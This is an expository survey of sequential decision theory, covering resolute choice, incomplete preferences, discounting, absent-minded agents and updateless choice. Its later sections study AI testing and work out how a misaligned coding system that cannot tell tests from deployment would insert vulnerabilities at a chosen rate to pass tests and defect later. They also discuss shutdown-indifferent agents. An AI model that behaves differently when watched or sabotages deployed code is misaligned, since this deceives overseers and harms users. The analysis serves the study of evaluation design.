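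Mark Machina replied in 1989 that consistency, as Hammond uses it, wrongly ignores risks the agent has already borne. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility may judge one part of a gamble by the other parts, including those that didn't happen. To such an agent, a million dollars won after an 89% risk of nothing is different from a million it was certain to get. On the branch, it should still count that risk and compare 1.2 with 1.1, so it gambles as it planned. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself. When the child who loses asks for another toss, the mother can refuse without inconsistency, because that child has already had a fair chance.

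Machina's agent and a resolute agent both gamble on the branch, but only Machina's agent prefers to gamble at that point. The resolute agent follows its plan against its present ranking. Both let the earlier part of the tree affect the later choice, which Hammond's principle forbids.

Hammond's argument shows what an agent must give up if it doesn't maximise expected utility, but it doesn't show that giving this up is irrational. Machina's position has a practical drawback, however, because the agent has to know which risks it has run and how far back to count them. An agent that reaches the branch without knowing about the 89% risk will take the sure million.

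### Solving the whole tree or only what is left

Huntley and Troffaes ask when an agent can safely ignore the rest of the tree, without assuming that the agent has probabilities or utilities. They start from a choice rule, which takes a set of gambles and what the agent has learned so far, and returns the gambles the agent finds acceptable. Applying this rule to a tree's complete policies gives a normal-form solution.

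There are then two ways to find out what the agent should do in a later part of the tree. One is to solve the whole tree and read off what the acceptable policies prescribe in that part. The other is to cut the part out and solve it alone. Huntley and Troffaes call a rule subtree perfect if the two answers always match wherever an acceptable policy can lead. They prove that a rule has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

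- Conditioning: if two gambles have the same reward in every state that is still possible, the agent accepts both or neither.
- Intersection: removing some options doesn't change which of the others the agent accepts, as long as at least one acceptable option remains. This is equivalent to ranking all gambles in a single order with ties allowed.
- Mixture: if the options differ only when some event occurs, the agent accepts exactly those it would accept on learning that the event had occurred.

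They also prove that a rule that meets these conditions gives the same answer in extensive form. The agent can keep a list of acceptable actions at each decision point, and the policies it can assemble from these lists are exactly the acceptable ones. This does not hold for every rule. Suppose someone accepted only two of the coding agent's testing policies, shipping exactly when the test passes and shipping exactly when it fails. The lists would have to allow both shipping and holding after either result, so the agent could also ship regardless or hold regardless.

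Expected utility passes if every chance branch has positive probability. The rule with a bonus for certainty fails the mixture condition. The two plans differ only on the 11% branch, but an agent using this rule accepts one plan at the start and the other after reaching that branch.

Pointwise dominance also fails. This rule rejects an option only if some other option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose the coding agent can't run its test but can sell the draft for 1, whether the code is good or bad. If it keeps the draft, it then chooses between shipping and holding, as before.

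| Plan | Payoff if code is good | Payoff if code is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | 1 |
| Keep, then ship | 10 | -20 |
| Keep, then hold | 0 | 0 |

In the whole tree, the rule accepts selling and shipping but rejects holding, because selling is better than holding in both states. Once the agent has kept the draft, it can no longer sell, and the rule accepts both shipping and holding. Removing the sale therefore makes holding acceptable, which violates the intersection condition.

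Backward induction can still work for this rule if the agent passes back plans instead of values. At the later choice, both shipping and holding survive. At the start, the agent compares both plans with selling and discards holding. This leaves the same two plans as a search of the whole table. Huntley and Troffaes prove that backward induction always works this way for pointwise dominance, so subtree perfectness is sufficient for backward induction but not necessary. Every plan the agent accepts at the start stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, but plans it rejected at the start can become acceptable along the way.

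### When the agent has no ranking at all

Pointwise dominance leaves some pairs of plans unranked, so an agent that uses it has incomplete preferences. An agent that has beliefs but can't settle on one probability can also have incomplete preferences. Suppose the coding agent thinks the probability p of good code is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and accepts a plan if it is best for at least one of these values. Shipping is worth 30p − 20, which ranges from -5 to 7. In the whole tree, selling is best when p is below 0.7, shipping is best when p is above 0.7, and holding is never best. But once the agent has kept the draft, holding is best when p is below 2/3.

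A gap in preferences is different from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between selling for 1 and shipping, raising the price to 2 would make it prefer to sell. Here, 2 also lies between -5 and 7, so the agent still has no preference.

An agent that chooses step by step can now get 0 when it could have had 1 for certain. It may keep the draft, since it might ship, and then hold, since holding has become acceptable. This is a money pump, a series of choices that leads to a sure loss. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must be complete. This money pump is non-forcing, because the agent's preferences allow the losing steps but don't require them. In a forcing money pump, the agent's preferences would require every step.

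Incomplete preferences have drawn interest in AI safety because of a 2023 proposal by Elliott Thornley. He wants to build agents that have no preference between outcomes that differ in when someone presses their shutdown button, so that they have no reason to cause or prevent a press. Petersen reports John Wentworth and David Lorell's objection that agents with such gaps in their preferences will play dominated strategies, and tries to show that they need not.

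His solution is a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now, then rules out any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier. After keeping the draft, the coding agent finds shipping and holding equally acceptable, but it remembers that it could have sold the draft for more than holding is worth, so it ships. An agent following this rule never has to act against its present preferences, because it uses the past only to choose among options it already accepts. A resolute agent with Allais's preferences, by contrast, has to turn down an option it now prefers.

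Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never follows a plan that was worse than another available one. For a naive agent, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For a sophisticated agent, the proof doesn't need this condition, although ordinary backward induction without the rule can still lead to a dominated outcome. A resolute agent avoids the problem in all these cases because it never carries out a plan it rejected at the start.

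### Does the history fill in the missing preferences?

The rule's drawback is that the agent must remember what it has turned down. An observer who sees the coding agent only after it has kept the draft would conclude that it prefers shipping to holding. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that, over many choices, such an agent will eventually behave as though its preferences were complete.

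He replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay in one direction with a bucket of water in another. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But this doesn't show that it prefers hay, and it might pick the water if offered the same choice again.

In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objects that fixing one policy before deployment only moves the problem to the start. An agent may find it acceptable either to plan for the button to be pressed or to plan for it not to be. Once it has picked one, it may act as though its preferences were complete, and resist anyone who tries to change the outcome. The critic cares about what the agent does, including whether it spends resources on controlling the button, rather than which plans it found acceptable beforehand.

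Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements. He maintains that the gaps are still needed, because an agent that strictly preferred one shutdown time would have a reason to make shutdown at that time more likely. Petersen's theorem answers the charge that agents with gaps must waste opportunities, but it doesn't show that an agent following a plan will leave its shutdown button alone.

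The mule example also assumes that the agent knew what choices it would face. If it meets unforeseen choices, its history may force it to pick one of two options it cannot compare. Petersen proves limits on this for trees without chance moves. If the new choices involve only outcomes the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If they add new outcomes, the agent remains free to choose between some options it cannot compare, provided that its preferences are transitive and the outcomes fall into classes that it can rank internally but not against each other. Suppose the agent ranks outcomes with the same shutdown time by how much money they bring, but can't compare outcomes with different shutdown times. However many unforeseen choices it meets, it never has to favour the best outcome for one shutdown time over the best outcome for another.

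### Discounting without reversals

For artificial agents, a designer can avoid the first kind of reversal by choosing how the agent weights future rewards. Lattimore and Hutter allow these weights to change with the agent's age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

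d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onward

Under this condition, the agent may scale its remaining weights up or down as it ages but can't change their ratios. Scaling never changes which plan is best, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. Suppose the weight of a later date relative to an earlier one changes as the agent ages. The agent will then reverse its choice between 1 at the later date and r at the earlier one if r lies between the old ratio and the new. Today, the present-biased agent gives tomorrow and the day after equal weight, a ratio of 1. When tomorrow comes, it gives the later day half the weight of the earlier one, a ratio of 0.5. Its task has a payoff of −6 on the earlier day and 8 on the later one, and 6/8 = 0.75 lies between the two ratios.

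| Discounting | Weight at time k of a reward at time t | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 until a set date, then 0 | Yes |
| Power | 1/tᵝ, with β above 1 | Yes |
| Constant horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Present bias | 1 now, 0.5 later | No |

If a reward's weight depends only on how long the agent must wait for it, geometric discounting is the only consistent kind. Strotz had already proved this for continuous time. Power discounting is also consistent, because its weights depend on the date, and it makes the agent more patient with age. With β = 2, the next step counts a quarter as much as the current one at age 1, and about 98% as much at age 100. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime to keep its agents consistent,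 and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to consistent discount sequences that decay faster.

An inconsistent agent can get the worst possible outcome. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows with waiting, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent with a constant horizon of two steps always prefers the larger reward one step ahead, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 takes 3/4 at the third step. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a constant horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay this way.

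A sophisticated agent with the same two-step horizon does better, because it treats its later selves as other players and looks for a subgame-perfect policy. This example has two such policies, collecting at every odd step and collecting at every even step. The odd-step policy gives 1/2 immediately, and the even-step policy gives 2/3 one step later. The agent's first self prefers the even-step policy, but the theory doesn't determine how its successive selves would settle on it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one subgame-perfect policy exists under their assumptions, and they see the problem of choosing among several as another reason to use consistent discounting.

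Sophisticated behaviour may also fail to maximise any single discounted sum. Suppose an agent weights its current reward and the next two by 2, 1 and 2, but one step later will weight the remaining two by 3 and 1. It can take 4 now, worth 8, or take 1 now and then choose between an immediate 3 and 1 followed by 3. The agent now values the patient sequence, 1, 1, 3, at 9. But its later self would take the immediate 3, which it values at 9, against 6 for waiting. The agent now values the resulting sequence, 1 then 3, at only 5, so it takes the 4. If the immediate 3 were only 1, the later self would wait, and the agent would choose the patient sequence. If a coin toss decides which of these problems the agent faces, its policy selects the 4 over the patient sequence in one half of the tree and does the reverse in the other. No fixed set of weights gives both preferences.

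Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, measured by its first set of weights on future rewards, is at most the sum of the changes from each set of weights to the next, added up to a time after which rewards hardly count. This bound covers a geometric agent that can look only a fixed number of steps ahead. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a lookahead of 50 steps, the agent loses at most about 0.05 out of a possible discounted total of almost 9.

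## What if the agent cannot remember, or cannot tell a test from deployment?

Even an agent with stable preferences can come to want a different plan if it forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein showed this with the example of the absent-minded driver, who is going home along a motorway with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second, which leads home, is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other. Both exits therefore belong to one information set, and a single journey can pass through it twice. Game theorists call this kind of imperfect recall absentmindedness.

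Since the driver can't treat the exits differently, a policy is a single number p, the probability of continuing at an exit. Its expected payoff is

U(p) = 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The best choice is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

A lone agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise, but this driver does, and has to do it separately at each exit. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0, and neither policy ever leads home. Tossing a coin once before setting out would only pick one of those two policies, so the driver couldn't average more than 1 that way. Kuhn's theorem, which makes the two ways of randomising equivalent, fails here.

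### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose the driver settles on 2/3, sets out and comes to an exit. Every journey reaches the first exit and two thirds of them reach the second, so a journey passes 5/3 exits on average, of which one is the first. In Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis, the driver therefore believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first exit. If the driver now resets the whole policy to q, for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

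3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − q) + q)

This is largest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. The driver therefore wants to change the plan after learning nothing new, since they always knew they would come to an exit. The change is also worse by the original standard, because a policy of 1/3 averages only 1. A driver who had planned on 1/3 would switch to 1/2 by the same reasoning. The only policy the driver would not want to change is 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

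Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no inconsistency. On their account, a driver at an exit decides only what to do at that exit and should take their behaviour at the other one as given. With the plan at 2/3, continuing from the first exit is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. The two options then compare as follows:

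Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

The driver is indifferent and so has no reason to deviate from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves proposed this approach as one way to restore consistency.

The calculation that resets everything goes wrong because it changes the policy but keeps the probability 3/5, which came from the old policy. Tewolde and colleagues describe a consistent way to reset everything. The driver uses the new policy to assign probabilities to whole journeys instead of to exits. Every journey reaches at least one exit, so reaching one doesn't rule out any journey. The expected payoff from q is then 4q − 3q², as it was before the driver set out, and the best choice is still 2/3.

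So the driver has no reason to depart from the plan when counting exits and deciding for one of them, or when counting journeys and deciding for both. Philosophers connect the first approach with causal decision theory, because the present act doesn't cause the act at the other exit, and the second with evidential decision theory, because the present act is evidence of what the driver does at the other exit. In every problem with one agent, the agent has no reason to depart from the best ex ante policy under either approach.

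### Why the best policy can be hard to find

The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial in p that includes a p² term. With several information sets, the expected payoff is a polynomial in all the action probabilities, because each ending contributes its payoff times the probabilities along its path. The sequence form requires perfect recall, so it can't make this polynomial linear.

Conversely, any polynomial in probabilities is the expected payoff of some forgetful agent. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2023) gives a general construction. For example, let x, y and z be an agent's probabilities of answering yes to three questions. The agent sees only the current question and remembers none of its answers. A fair coin toss selects one of two series. In one, the agent answers the first question twice and the second once, and gets 4 if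 it says yes each time. In the other, it answers all three questions once, and loses 6 if it says yes each time. All other endings are worth 0, so the agent's expected payoff is 2x²y − 3xyz.

Maximising polynomials is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. One well-known problem in this class is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a long list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". This problem can also be restated as a decision problem for a forgetful agent. One condition is picked at random, and the agent has to say whether each of its three variables is true or false, one at a time. The agent sees only the name of the current variable, and it gets 1 if its answers meet the condition. Because it doesn't know which condition was picked,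 it has to treat each variable the same way in every condition. It can get 1 for certain only if some assignment meets them all.

The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. If each condition names three different variables, an agent that answers by tossing coins scores 7/8 on average. It is NP-hard to distinguish problems where the best possible score is 1 from problems where it is at most slightly above 7/8. This difficulty doesn't depend on absentmindedness, since the agent in this example never meets the same question twice in one run.

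A more modest aim is to find a policy that no change to a single act would improve, which is the condition Aumann, Hart and Perry set for their driver. This is much easier because the gain from such a change is a slope of the polynomial. For the driver, the difference in expected payoff between continuing and exiting, multiplied by the average number of exits he reaches on a journey, is 4 − 6p, which is the derivative of 4p − 3p². Methods that repeatedly move uphill can therefore find such a policy, at least approximately, in a reasonable time.

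The policy may still be poor. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a motorway with three exits, where the third is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 0. A driver who always exits gets 0. Changing a single decision doesn't help, because continuing once leads to the second exit, which is also worth 0. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit would average 8/9.

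### Sixty-one problems

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight algorithms on 61 problems. Some problems describe an agent being tested, some are random trees, and the rest are searches in which the agent must forget every unsuitable candidate for privacy. These searches resemble a game of Battleship in which the player forgets each miss.

One of the eight, the commercial solver Gurobi, guarantees the best policy if it finishes. The others only look for a policy that no single act improves. Three of these use gradients, and four are versions of regret matching, a method behind several strong poker programs. Regret matching keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done than the current policy, and it chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. Five of the eight did as follows:

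| Algorithm | Share of problems it finished | Share where its value was the best found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| Regret matching+ | 90% | 70% |

Gurobi failed on testing problems with more than about 100,000 points and on other problems with more than about 20,000. Regret matching did well without any tuning, while AMSGrad used the best of 27 settings for each problem. In the individual results in the main text, regret matching was at most about 16 times faster than plain gradient descent when both finished, so the abstract's claim that it often wins "by orders of magnitude" needs some care. AMSGrad finished more often than either method, though it found worse policies in the largest privacy problems.

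In three of the random problems, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a better policy than any of the fast methods, so those methods had missed the optimum. But on each testing problem in the main results, all the fast methods reached the same value, which was optimal wherever Gurobi could confirm it. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it gives little reason to hope that a capable AI system would be unable to work out its best policy for an ordinary series of tests.

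### Why an AI agent would forget, and which payoff it should count

Tewolde and colleagues argue in their 2023 and 2024 papers that there are often good reasons to model a computer as forgetful, even though it has plenty of memory. A system may have to delete private data after using it, or copies of one program may run on many machines without communicating. Suppose a recommendation system runs on thousands of phones and can compare results only at the end of the day. If every copy follows the same deterministic policy, all users see the same content and the system learns very little, so the copies should randomise, as the driver does.

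Forgetting can even be useful. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) consider an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it, but risks theft by doing so. A buyer's AI agent could inspect the idea and forget it if no sale follows. This works only if the inventor can be sure that the agent has kept no copy, which is a commitment problem. Schlegel and Sun suggest using secure hardware that can prove which program it is running, though they note that researchers have demonstrated attacks on such hardware.

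An agent that forgets can also evaluate its choices either in advance (ex ante) or at the moment of acting, which Tewolde and colleagues call the de se view. Both evaluations rank the actions in the same order whenever the agent has some chance of reaching the choice, provided it reasons in one of the consistent ways. They can differ in how much importance they give the choice, because only the ex ante evaluation multiplies a gain by the probability of reaching it.

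Tewolde and colleagues prefer the ex ante view for AI agents and teams. They think such an agent should care about its effect on the overall objective, even if it controls only the present act. The de se view, which they find in Strotz's work and in Piccione and Rubinstein's, may suit people, who care about how things go for their current selves. The ex ante view also avoids having to choose beliefs for situations that the policy never reaches.

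The argument is convincing for a designer who is ranking policies, because the overall objective is hers. It is weaker as a prediction of what a system will do, because a system that computes its best action on the spot may give no weight to how unlikely its situation was beforehand. The ex ante view also leaves out off-path behaviour, which can influence other players, as in the entry game.

### A test that looks like the real thing

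The absent-minded driver problem also describes an AI system being tested before deployment. Suppose a company gives a coding system one test task and deploys it only if its code is secure. The system can comply by writing secure code or defect by deliberately inserting a vulnerability. Suppose defecting in deployment is worth 4 to the system and complying there is worth 1, while defecting in the test gets it 0 because the company doesn't deploy it. If the system can't tell the test from deployment and remembers nothing between them, it faces the same problem as the driver, and its best policy is to comply with probability 2/3.

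With two tests, the same system does best by complying with probability 8/9, and with three, by always complying. In the one-test case, a system that reset its policy as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does would defect with probability 2/3 and so fail the test twice as often. Predictions of how a system will behave in a test therefore depend on how it reasons about its own uncertainty as well as on its goals.

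*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a larger case, in which the company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no defection, uses the system 10,000 times. The company initially considers the system equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned system always complies, and the analysis requires only that a misaligned one behave as if it were choosing strategically.

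Write N for the number of tests and p for the probability that the misaligned system defects on any one task. Set its payoff from each use in deployment at 1 for defecting and u for complying, and at 0 if the company never deploys it. Up to a constant factor for the number of uses, it maximises

(1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)u]

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is the average payoff per use afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives

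p = 1 − N / ((N + 1)(1 − u))

If the system gets nothing from complying (u = 0), p is 1/1,001. The system then passes all the tests about 37% of the time, and when it does pass, it produces about 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses.

Kovařík and colleagues state the formula for any u below 1, but it gives a negative probability when u is above 1/(N + 1). The best p is then 0. With 1,000 tests, a misaligned system that gets 1 for defecting and even 0.01 from each use in which it complies should never defect, so the company has nothing to catch. If u is slightly negative, at -0.001, the system defects about twice in 1,000 tasks and passes all the tests only 14% of the time. The effect of adding tests therefore depends on u. With u = 0, the chance of passing never falls below about 37%, but the system's rate of defection keeps falling as tests are added.

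These results depend on the system having the same p in tests and deployment. Kovařík and colleagues compare this with two other assumptions. One is that the system has a fixed defection rate, such as 1%, and doesn't respond to the tests. The other is that it always knows whether it is in a test, so it can have separate policies for tests and deployment.

| Assumption about a misaligned system | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses |
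|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% defection rate | 0.004% | about 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| Same p everywhere, u = 0 | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Knows when it is in a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The company sees a perfect score in all three cases. That score is nearly conclusive under the first assumption, but under the last it gives the company no reason to change its initial beliefs. Tests can still set a lower limit on what such a system can do.

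Kovařík and colleagues warn that the middle row doesn't guarantee that enough tests will make the harm as small as the company likes. The row assumes that the company notices every defection and that a single defection proves misalignment. In practice, aligned systems make mistakes too. Some harm may also go unnoticed, and testing can't discourage harm that the company can't detect.

### Catching a bad agent or improving its behaviour

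*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) describes two ways that tests can help, called screening and discipline. Screening is identifying misaligned systems before deployment. Discipline is the effect of tests on a misaligned system that is deployed anyway, which still behaves well some of the time because it can't be sure it isn't in a test. The company in the model can only choose the tests and decide whether to deploy the system. It can't punish the system or restrict its actions.

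Suppose, as in the coding agent example, that good work is worth 10 to the company and bad work -20, and that half of all systems are misaligned. A misaligned system gets 4 from bad work in deployment, -1 from good work and 0 if the company doesn't deploy it. It will accept doing good work up to 80% of the time, because at 80% its expected payoff is 0.8 × (-1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as if it weren't deployed.

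If the company requires a perfect score over a great many tests, it catches almost every misaligned system, deploys only the aligned half, and averages 5. It can do better by setting the pass mark just below 80%. A misaligned system's best response is then to do good work slightly more often than the pass mark requires, or about 80% of the time, which makes it worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the company. Deploying both kinds averages close to 7.

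The second scheme depends on the company committing to the pass mark. Once it expects a misaligned system to do good work 80% of the time, it gains by deploying that system whatever its score. A system that foresaw this would have no reason to do good work. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment, the company's average payoff can't exceed 5. It can reach 5 by running only five tests and requiring a perfect score. The misaligned system then does good work with probability 2/3 and passes 13% of the time. When it passes, deploying it gives the company an average payoff of 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0.

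A company could also create uncertainty without making the system forget, by running a random number of tests. A system that remembers all its past tasks still doesn't know whether the next one is real. This works as well as forgetting if the company can commit in advance and there can be many tests, but it achieves nothing without commitment, because there has to be a last possible round. A misaligned system that reaches that round knows the task is real and does bad work. The company foresees this and won't deploy in that round unless it was already confident enough to deploy without tests. That makes the previous round the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it.

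| Company's highest average payoff | Can commit to a testing rule | Cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't remember or recognise tests | close to 7 | 5 |
| The system remembers, and the number of tests is random | close to 7 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues think commitment is an especially strong assumption in the second row, because an effective random scheme must sometimes have the company deploy a system it would rather not. Their results also assume that the system follows a policy that is best ex ante and does not want to revise it when acting. An agent that forgets may not meet this assumption, as the driver example shows.

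### How realistic is the assumption?

Tests can work even if a system has some ability to tell them from deployment. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough tests, a company that can commit still catches almost every misaligned system if anything the system might observe has at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test. This may take many tests. If the system misbehaves only after an observation that appears in one test in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

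Kovařík and colleagues' evidence on real systems comes mostly from before May 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models. The researchers report that models in public use had correctly recognised some evaluations. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, for example, identified a test as a test and, in that case, decided against giving deliberately wrong answers. They judged models' scores on benchmarks of situational awareness, meaning a system's understanding of its own circumstances, to be "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive", and expected the scores to rise. The individual cases don't show how often models recognise tests, but they establish that the assumption of indistinguishable tests can fail, so the middle row of the earlier table is unsafe as a default.

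A measured rate of test recognition would be useful, but a company deciding how far to trust a clean result would also need to know how often the system can be certain that a task is real. This second rate may matter more. Suppose a system with u = 0 recognises 99% of tests but can never be sure that it is in deployment. Only about ten of the 1,000 tests then influence what it does when it is unsure. In the model, it defects on about 10% of the tasks it is unsure about and passes only 37% of the time, so the tests are much less informative but still reveal something. Now suppose that the system recognises no tests, but that 1% of deployed tasks could not possibly be tests. The model then predicts a perfect test score and about 100 vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, and more tests would change neither figure.

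## What if payoffs depend on the policy and not only on the acts?

A predictor that can work out an agent's policy can reward the agent for what it would have done in a situation that never came up, whereas a company that tests an AI system has to wait and see what the system does. The standard example of such a predictor comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong.

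A predictor that never lies and never errs tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent first learns of this after the coin has landed tails. It will never meet the predictor again, and its answer has no other effects.

| Policy when asked | Result after tails | Result after heads | Ex ante value |
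|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | -$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the coin is tossed, paying is better by $4,950 in expectation. When the agent has to act, it knows that the coin landed tails, so paying loses $100. An agent that had known about the arrangement for years but hadn't bound itself would face the same conflict once it saw tails, so the conflict isn't caused by surprise.

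Choosing once and choosing at every step disagree here because they are equivalent only when payoffs depend on acts alone. After heads the agent does nothing, yet it gets $10,000 or nothing depending on its instruction for tails. In the splitting formula, U = M + P(I) × V(I), I is the information set where the predictor asks for money, and M is the contribution from runs that miss I. The proof of equivalence assumes that M stays the same when the designer rewrites the instruction at I. But changing "refuse" to "pay" raises M by 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000. It also lowers V(I) by 100 and leaves P(I) at 0.5, so U rises by 5,000 − 50 = 4,950. Act-time evaluation includes only V(I), so it omits the 5,000.

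An analyst could also model the predictor as a second player who decides after heads whether to pay. Payoffs would then depend only on acts again, but this player would react to the policy itself, which the theorem also rules out.

The conflict disappears if the predictor makes its prediction after heads by running a copy of the agent that can't tell it is a copy. The agent's information set then has two points, a real request after tails and a simulated one after heads. If the agent gives each a probability of 1/2 and cares about the money the original receives, paying has an expected value of $4,950 even at the moment of acting. The simulated request is like a test that the agent can't distinguish from deployment. But a predictor might instead prove something about the agent's code without running it, in which case there is no copy that the agent could be.

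### Choosing without updating

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed updateless choice, which leads the agent to pay. The agent is an AI's decision algorithm that knows its own source code S and receives an input X containing all its memories and observations. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S in some places and may contain predictors of S in others. For each possible output, the algorithm works out how the world would go if S gave that output on input X. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility under its original probabilities, still counting the possibilities that X has ruled out.

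In the mugging, X is the request after tails. If S answers X with "pay", the agent loses $100 in the half of the possibilities where the coin lands tails, and gains $10,000 in the other half, where it lands heads and the predictor works out the same answer. The gain outweighs the loss, so the agent pays.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because its output can depend on its input. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. As someone draws the balls one by one, an AI states the probability that the next one is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates. The AI's instruction for "one red so far" affects its score only in the half of all orders that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. The other orders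 contribute the same amount whatever the instruction is, so they don't change the best answer. Their contribution is M in the splitting formula, and updateless choice and ordinary updating agree as long as M stays constant.

Dai found a fault in this first version and corrected it in February 2010. Suppose a predictor copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and picks A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing otherwise.

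Copy 1 asks what would follow if S answered "1" with A. S might then answer "2" with A as well. By symmetry, if S answered "1" with B, it would also answer "2" with B, so both options are worth nothing. Alternatively, S might answer "2" with B. By symmetry, if S answered "1" with B, it would then answer "2" with A, so both options are worth $10 and copy 1 may as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing. The first version could succeed if it started out believing, for example, that copy 2 will pick B regardless, but then someone has already put the coordination into its beliefs.

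The later version chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. The expected utility of a mapping f is

EU(f) = Σ p(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over the ways E that the world could go, p(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the best mapping before looking at its input, then returns whatever that mapping prescribes for the input.

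| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| B | B | 0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie at $10. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way, and each follows its own part of the chosen mapping. The first version was enough for the mugging because only one instruction mattered there, and it is also enough when several instructions matter but their contributions are added together. With the two copies, the value of one instruction depends on the other, so the agent has to choose them together. Dai's correction covers copies with the same code and the same preferences, but he left open how different agents should coordinate.

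### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

Dai's rule requires the agent to judge what its choice implies about a prediction that it can't affect. Decision theorists usually discuss this using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full.

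When an agent acts more than once, there are two ways to treat its choices as evidence, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter show in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e the observation that follows and u(e) its reward. The agent's model μ includes probabilities for its own acts. An agent that treats only its next act as evidence uses

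V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × [ u(e) + V(h, a, e) ]

An agent that treats its whole policy π as evidence uses

V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, π) × [ u(e) + V(h, a, e) ]

where conditioning on π means assuming that all its later acts will agree with π. Both sums run over the possible observations. For causal decision theory the distinction disappears. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the next observation the same probabilities as intervening on the next act alone, because an intervention is never evidence about anything that came before it.

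In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the box is initially as likely to be full as empty.

| Policy | Value by next act | Value by whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
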